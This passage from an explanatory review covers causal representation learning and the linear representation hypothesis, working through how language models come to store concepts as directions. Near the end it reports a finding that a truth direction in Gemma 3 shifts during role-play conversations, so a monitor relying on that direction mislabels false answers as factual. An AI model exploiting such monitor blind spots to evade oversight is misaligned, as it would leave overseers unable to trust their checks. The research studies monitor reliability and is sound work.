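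The hidden variables can have any distribution, but the filtering must have normally distributed errors and no concept's direction can be a combination of the others. The datasets must also separate the concepts. For colour and size, for example, one dataset must filter on colour but not size, and another on size but not colour. The order, scale and zero point of the concepts remain unknown, as does everything in the hidden space unrelated to them. In simulations with up to four concepts and eight hidden variables, the average correlation between estimated and true values was between 0.86 and 0.98.

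### The context module

Markham, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *Intervening to Learn and Compose Causally Disentangled Representations*, built a component that adds controllable concepts to an existing model. The published version appeared at the Conference on Causal Learning and Reasoning in April 2026. The base model has an encoder, which turns an image into an embedding, and a decoder, which does the reverse. The context module goes just before the decoder and has three layers:

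- The expressive layer turns random input into a separate source of variation for each concept.
- The intervention layer combines these into values for the concepts. It has one set of weights for ordinary data and another for each concept that an intervention can change.
- The representation layer converts the concept values into an embedding for the decoder.

To change a concept such as background colour, the user switches to the weights for that intervention. The user can also combine several interventions, including combinations that never occurred in training. The module learns only the overall effect of each source of variation on the concepts, which is easier to estimate than a causal graph.

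Markham and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits (Morpho-MNIST), rendered 3D objects (3DIdent) and two versions of quad, a set of simulated images in which they could vary colour, shape, size and orientation. They trained the models with interventions on one concept at a time, then used them to generate images with two changed concepts. The table gives the distance between these images and real examples of the same combinations, so lower is better. The digits dataset has no real examples of combinations to compare with.

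| Model | quad, independent concepts | quad, dependent concepts | 3DIdent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module, trained from scratch | 0.081 | 0.127 | 0.051 |
| Module, fine-tuned with base model | 0.086 | 0.121 | 0.063 |
| Module, base model frozen | 0.132 | 0.134 | 0.063 |
| Base model alone, all data pooled | 0.248 | 0.212 | 0.056 |

The module clearly helps on quad. On 3DIdent its advantage is slight, and a trained model with the module added did worse than the base model alone, although Markham and colleagues write that their fine-tuned models consistently outperform the base models. The base model has no controls for individual concepts, so its good score on 3DIdent suggests that the distance measure is a poor test of control there. The paper includes an identifiability theorem, but Markham and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that their experiments clearly violate its assumptions, so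 the quad results support the design but not the theorem.

### Why build models to be interpretable?

Moran and Aragam distinguish between generating data and understanding it. A model can generate convincing images even if its hidden variables aren't identifiable, because models with different hidden variables can produce the same images. Understanding the model requires knowing what its hidden variables stand for.

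The two main ways to seek that understanding are to explain a model after training it or to build it with interpretable parts from the start. Moran and Aragam favour the second. They cite Cynthia Rudin's argument that explanations fitted after training may not reflect what the model computes. They also cite a 2024 proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that many explanation methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour.

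They add that non-identifiability makes it hard to certify a model's behaviour with such explanations. In the weather example, one training run might produce the factors rain and traffic, and another might produce the two blends. Calling the first factor "rain" would be correct for one run and wrong for the other, though both models fit the data equally well.

This argument is strongest when the goal is to learn about the world. A biologist who wants to know which processes drive a cell has no use for a rotated mixture of them. The argument is weaker when the goal is to check one particular model, because what that model computes doesn't depend on whether training might have produced a different one. The person checking it has the exact weights and can alter an internal variable to see what happens.

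Aragam's own work provides some support for studying trained models. Rajendran and colleagues pushed the internal vectors of LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters, towards truthful answers during a multiple-choice test. Accuracy rose from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with 25.8% for a push in a random direction. The gain was modest and the model's prediction loss worsened from 2.16 to 2.61, but nobody had designed LLaMA to have an adjustable variable for truth. Moran and Aragam also grant that tools for explaining trained models have already provided insight into image and language models.

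They also acknowledge that identifiability doesn't guarantee that a variable means anything to people. Principal component analysis, for example, produces well-defined factors that are often hard to interpret. There is also no formal definition of "meaningful". "Size" could be physical size, file size or the size of a population, so a model usually needs labels or other information from people to learn the intended concept. The choice of datasets in the work by Rajendran and colleagues is therefore important, because the filters specify which concepts the model should learn.

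Estimation is another problem. Moran and Aragam write that no general framework for it has emerged, and that progress in training generative models hasn't carried over directly to causal representation learning. The optimization is highly nonconvex, and statisticians know little about how much data these methods need or what happens if the assumptions are wrong. Most of the theory also assumes fewer hidden variables than measurements, while some of the main methods for finding concepts in language models assume many more concepts than the model's vectors have dimensions. Moran and Aragam describe a large pretrained model with causal interpretability as still a "tantalizing possibility."

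### What Aragam thinks generative models lack

Aragam's Chicago Booth biography says more broadly that generative models still lack skills essential for "genuinely autonomous intelligence", including abstraction, logic and causal reasoning. The page includes a 2025–2026 course schedule, so the statement probably predates the mathematical results of late 2026.

Those results make the claim about logic hard to defend. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP that month. This algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every step. A system that can produce such a proof can carry out long chains of valid reasoning, which seems to require some capacity for abstraction.

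In Aragam's research, abstraction usually means finding a few meaningful variables in raw data such as pixels or gene measurements. Writing a mathematical proof doesn't test this, because a proof starts from concepts that people have already defined. It doesn't test causal reasoning from data either, because a theorem involves no noisy measurements, hidden causes or experiments. A correct proof also doesn't show how the model that produced it represents the ideas in it.

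The biography doesn't mention AI risk, safety or governance. But Kivva, Aragam and colleagues warned in a 2021 paper that if a hidden variable is private information, methods like theirs could recover it from publicly released data.

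## Why do language models represent concepts as directions?

Rajendran and colleagues assumed that a concept is a direction in a model's hidden space. The assumption goes back to 2013, when researchers reported that subtracting a model's word embedding for "queen" from its embedding for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". Gender seems to have one direction, whatever else the words mean. Researchers have since found directions for sentiment, truthfulness and latitude. The claim that neural networks generally store concepts this way is called the linear representation hypothesis.

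How well the pattern holds depends on the test. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in an early test but under 30% in a larger one. Still, it's odd that the pattern exists at all, because developers train language models only to predict the next word. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) tried to explain how that training could produce it.

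### A simple model of the next word

Their explanation starts from a latent variable model in which the hidden variables are yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a word is royal or female. A context fixes some of the concepts and leaves the rest open. The next token (a word or piece of a word) then reveals all of them.

Their example is the unfinished sentence "The ruler of a kingdom is a". Suppose three concepts describe whether the next word is a person, whether it is royal, and its gender. The sentence fixes the first two but leaves gender unknown, so the context is (1, 1, ⋄). The probability of each gender depends only on the concepts the sentence has fixed. If the gender is male, the next token is "king", or (1, 1, 0). If it is female, the next token is "queen", or (1, 1, 1). Three concepts allow 2³ = 8 tokens and 3³ = 27 contexts, because each concept is either 0 or 1 in a token but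 can also be unknown in a context.

The language model has no access to the concepts. It assigns a vector f(x) to each context x and a vector g(y) to each token y, and predicts

p̂(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. This formula, the softmax, is also the last step in real language models. A token is likely if its vector has a large inner product with the context's vector.

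### Matching odds

The first route to linearity comes from dividing one prediction by another. The sum cancels, which leaves

ln [p̂(king | x) / p̂(queen | x)] = f(x)·(g(king) − g(queen)).

Suppose gender is independent of the other concepts and 60% of words are male. Whenever the context leaves gender open, the log-odds of male against female should be ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the model has learned this for "king" against "queen" and for "man" against "woman", the two difference vectors have the same inner product with every such context vector. They therefore have the same component in the subspace those context vectors span, so they are parallel within it.

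If gender does depend on other concepts, the differences need not be parallel, but they still lie in a small subspace. The subspace has at most 2ᵏ dimensions if k concepts are directly linked to gender.

Earlier researchers had explained word vectors in much the same way. But the condition is demanding because it covers every pair of words in every context that leaves gender open. The model would need the right ratio of "man" to "woman" even after "The ruler of a kingdom is a", where both words should have zero probability. The argument also leaves out contexts that settle the gender, because the correct odds there are zero or infinite and have no finite logarithm.

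### What gradient descent adds

The second route relies on those excluded contexts. When the context shows that the person is female, "king" should have zero probability. A softmax can approach zero but never reach it, so training can keep reducing the error by making the vectors longer.

Let v = g(queen) − g(king), and let w₁ and w₀ be the vectors for contexts that say only "female" and only "male". The two ratios that should be zero are

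p̂(king | female) / p̂(queen | female) = exp(−w₁·v),
p̂(queen | male) / p̂(king | male) = exp(w₀·v).

Making both small means minimizing exp(−w₁·v) + exp(w₀·v). Part of next-word prediction is therefore a binary classification task, in which the vector v has to separate the two contexts, with a positive inner product for "female" and a negative one for "male".

Many vectors can separate the contexts, but gradient descent favours one direction. Suppose w₁ = (1, 0), w₀ = (0, −1) and v = (a, b). The loss is e⁻ᵃ + e⁻ᵇ, and any v with two positive coordinates separates the contexts. At v = (3, 1) the loss is 0.42, while an equally long vector on the diagonal, (2.24, 2.24), has a loss of only 0.21. From (3, 1), the loss falls at a rate of 0.37 as the second coordinate grows and only 0.05 as the first grows, so gradient descent increases the second faster. The smaller coordinate catches up while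 both keep growing, and v turns towards the diagonal. The diagonal is the max-margin direction, which separates the contexts by the widest gap for a vector of a given length.

The difference between "woman" and "man" is trained on the same two contexts with the same loss, so it turns towards the same diagonal even if it starts elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues proved that if the context vectors are held fixed, all the difference vectors for a concept converge to one direction. They also proved that when the context vectors change during training, the token differences still line up with w₁ − w₀ if all the vectors involved start out equally long and at right angles to each other. Random vectors with many dimensions nearly meet that condition.

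Both theorems cover only part of the training problem, the case of one concept and two contexts. The argument is that this part matters most because near-zero probabilities require the largest differences between vectors, so they should dominate the final directions. The directions also depend on the variety of training contexts. In an example with three concepts, when every training context fixed both of the first two, the direction for the second depended on the value of the first. Training on all the contexts removed that dependence.

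### Why unrelated concepts are nearly at right angles

Directions for unrelated concepts, such as gender and plural number, tend to be almost orthogonal in language models, though the softmax doesn't require this. Suppose two concepts have the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. Doubling the first coordinate of every token vector and halving it in every context vector leaves all the predictions unchanged, but the directions become (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose inner product is 3 rather than 0. So, as with the rotated factors for rain and traffic, the data alone don't determine the angle between the directions.

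Jiang and colleagues again use odds to explain why the directions for independent concepts are orthogonal. If gender and number are independent, learning that the next word is singular doesn't change the odds of "king" against "queen", so the resulting change in the context vector must be orthogonal to g(king) − g(queen). If gradient descent has also aligned the context and token directions for each concept, as in the second theorem, the token directions for gender and number are orthogonal.

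In simulations, the directions were nearly orthogonal even for concepts that depended on each other. This is probably because training makes the difference vectors very long while the inner products between different concepts stay moderate, so the cosine of the angle is close to zero. Real language models also represent concepts in a space with many dimensions, where Lee and colleagues note that even random concepts are nearly orthogonal, so near-orthogonality in these models is weak evidence for any particular theory.

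The vectors of related words are not orthogonal. In an earlier paper from the group, *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality*, Jiang, Aragam and Veitch (2023) asked whether "eggplant" and "tomato" become independent after accounting for "vegetable". They remove the part of each vector along "vegetable" and check whether the remainders are orthogonal. For example, if vegetable is (1, 0, 0), eggplant (1, 1, 0) and tomato (1, 0, 1), the last two have a cosine similarity of 0.5, but the remainders (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are orthogonal. The algebra is the same as for partial correlation in statistics.

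The researchers applied this approach to CLIP, a model that matches text with images, using nine categories of ten words each. Removing a category word's vector reduced the similarity among words in that category more than the similarity between categories. However, removing "food" also made beverages much less alike, perhaps because "food" can mean any nourishment. The vectors were too noisy for exact orthogonality, so the researchers required the remainders to be orthogonal only on average.

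### Simulations and LLaMA-2

To test the theory of linear representations, Jiang and colleagues generated random DAGs of concepts with random probabilities. They hid some of the values in each sample and trained a model to predict the complete set. The table gives average cosine similarities between difference vectors for the same concept, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The last column compares token differences with context differences.

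| Training data | Tokens | Contexts | Tokens and contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 concepts, complete | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| 7 concepts, complete | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |
| 10 concepts, limited contexts | 0.974 | 0.946 | 0.959 |
| 10 concepts, limited contexts and missing combinations | 0.951 | 0.777 | 0.855 |
| 12 concepts, limited contexts and missing combinations | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.696 |

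The token directions stay largely consistent throughout, but the context directions are much less consistent when some combinations of concepts never occur, as must be true of real language. The researchers suggest that the larger models needed more training, or that the missing combinations add zero probabilities that misalign the vectors.

They also tested the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. They measured token differences using word pairs for 27 concepts, including plurals, verb endings and translations. Pairs for the same concept had noticeably similar directions, which were almost orthogonal to those for other concepts. They measured context differences using passages from books in two languages. The difference between French and Spanish contexts was closer to the French–Spanish token direction, and to the token directions for other language pairs, than to the directions for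 unrelated concepts.

A harder test used pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as one about a truck "going so fast" and the same sentence with "slow". The average cosine similarity between the context difference and the matching word difference was 0.042, compared with 0.011 for mismatched pairs. The theory predicts higher similarity for matching pairs, but 0.042 is an angle of nearly 88 degrees, so even the matching vectors are close to orthogonal. Jiang and colleagues attribute the low values to the complexity of language and say the partial alignment "strongly" validates their theory, which overstates the evidence. The results fit the theory, but they don't show that gradient descent caused the alignment.

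### Simplifications and later theory

The model greatly simplifies language by treating concepts as binary and giving each combination of concepts its own token. LLaMA-2 has 32,000 tokens, so at most 14 binary concepts could have a token for every combination. The vectors also come from lookup tables, so training can move each one freely. In a real model, a neural network computes the context vectors, and training that changes one also changes others. Jiang and colleagues see an advantage in leaving out the network, since their explanation then doesn't depend on the architecture, but this also means the theory can't explain what happens inside the network.

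Lee and colleagues make the related criticism that the softmax argument applies only to the last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest directions in the middle layers. Nobody has explained why directions tend to be clearest there. In one 28-layer model, directions for traits such as truthfulness and refusal worked best at layer 15. Some concepts also aren't represented as directions. Several models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle, which a yes-or-no concept can't describe.

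Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, removed two of the simplifications. Their concepts can have any finite number of values, and different combinations can produce the same text. They proved that a well-trained model's context vector is approximately

f(x) ≈ A · [log p(c | x)] + b,

where the bracket lists the log-probability of every combination of concepts c given the context, A is a matrix and b a constant vector. Changes in the evidence for a concept therefore move the vector linearly, without any appeal to gradient descent. The approximation requires the context and next token together to almost determine the concepts, so the one-to-one assumption is weaker but not gone. Nor can one generally invert A to recover every probability. Twenty binary concepts have over a million combinations, far more than the dimensions of a typical context vector.

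Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) proved in *All or None* that, under suitable conditions, either all or none of the language models that make identical predictions have a given linear property. The parts of the models' vectors that affect predictions must be related by an invertible linear map, even if the vectors have different numbers of dimensions. Such a map keeps parallel lines parallel but may not preserve right angles.

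So if two models make exactly the same predictions, gradient descent can't explain why only one has parallel differences. But the argument about gradient descent concerns zero probabilities, which a softmax only approaches. Two models can both assign probabilities close to zero without making identical predictions, so the two results are compatible.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguished the claim that a model stores features by adding up directions from the claim that a linear probe, a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates, can read each feature back. Researchers often merge the two. Suppose "cat" is stored as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1). These directions are 45 degrees apart, yet the probe (1, −1) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and the probe (0, 1) gives 0 for "cat" and 1 for "happy". The stored directions needn't be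 orthogonal to each other, because each probe only has to be orthogonal to the other feature's direction.

They then asked how many neurons a layer needs to store m features if at most k are active at once. For linear probes, a number proportional to k² log m is enough, and nearly that many are necessary. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons. With more complicated decoding, a number proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. Doubling k therefore requires about four times as many neurons with linear probes, but only about twice as many with more complicated decoding.

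### When the context changes the answer

A direction is less useful if its meaning depends on the surrounding text. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, found that context could easily disrupt factual recall in small open models. GPT-2 completed "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", but answered "Chicago" when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the tower is not in Chicago. The researchers suggested that the models work partly like an associative memory, in which words in the context act as cues regardless of the sentence's meaning.

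They studied this in a one-layer transformer, a minimal version of the network behind language models. Each token stood for a string of binary concepts, and the context contained mostly tokens similar to the answer. Attention combined information across the context, and a second component, the value matrix, mapped the result to the answer. The similarity between two token vectors fell roughly in a straight line as the tokens differed in more concepts, as one would expect if each concept had its own direction. However, the task ignores word order, and deeper transformers can do much more.

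Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a related problem in a newer model, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. They used yes-or-no questions to find a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers. To make sure the direction didn't just track which answer the model would give, they included examples in which the prompt told the model to give the opposite answer to every question. They then replayed conversations in which a chatbot claimed to be conscious or described the spiritual power of chakras.

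Basic science facts stayed on the correct side of the direction, but answers about the topic of the conversation switched sides, so a monitor using the direction would have labelled false answers as factual. The accuracy of the model's own answers also fell, from 77.8% to zero on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, and when two chatbots in a script argued over whether they were conscious, the representation switched back and forth with the speaker. This suggests that the direction partly tracks what fits the role the model is playing.

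*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) offers a possible explanation, tracing a truth direction to the tendency of true statements to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. If so, a conversation full of false claims could change what the direction measures. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations and didn't establish the mechanism. Their results don't contradict the 2024 theory, whose token vectors stay fixed during a conversation. But they show that a direction found for a concept in one setting may not mean the same thing in another.
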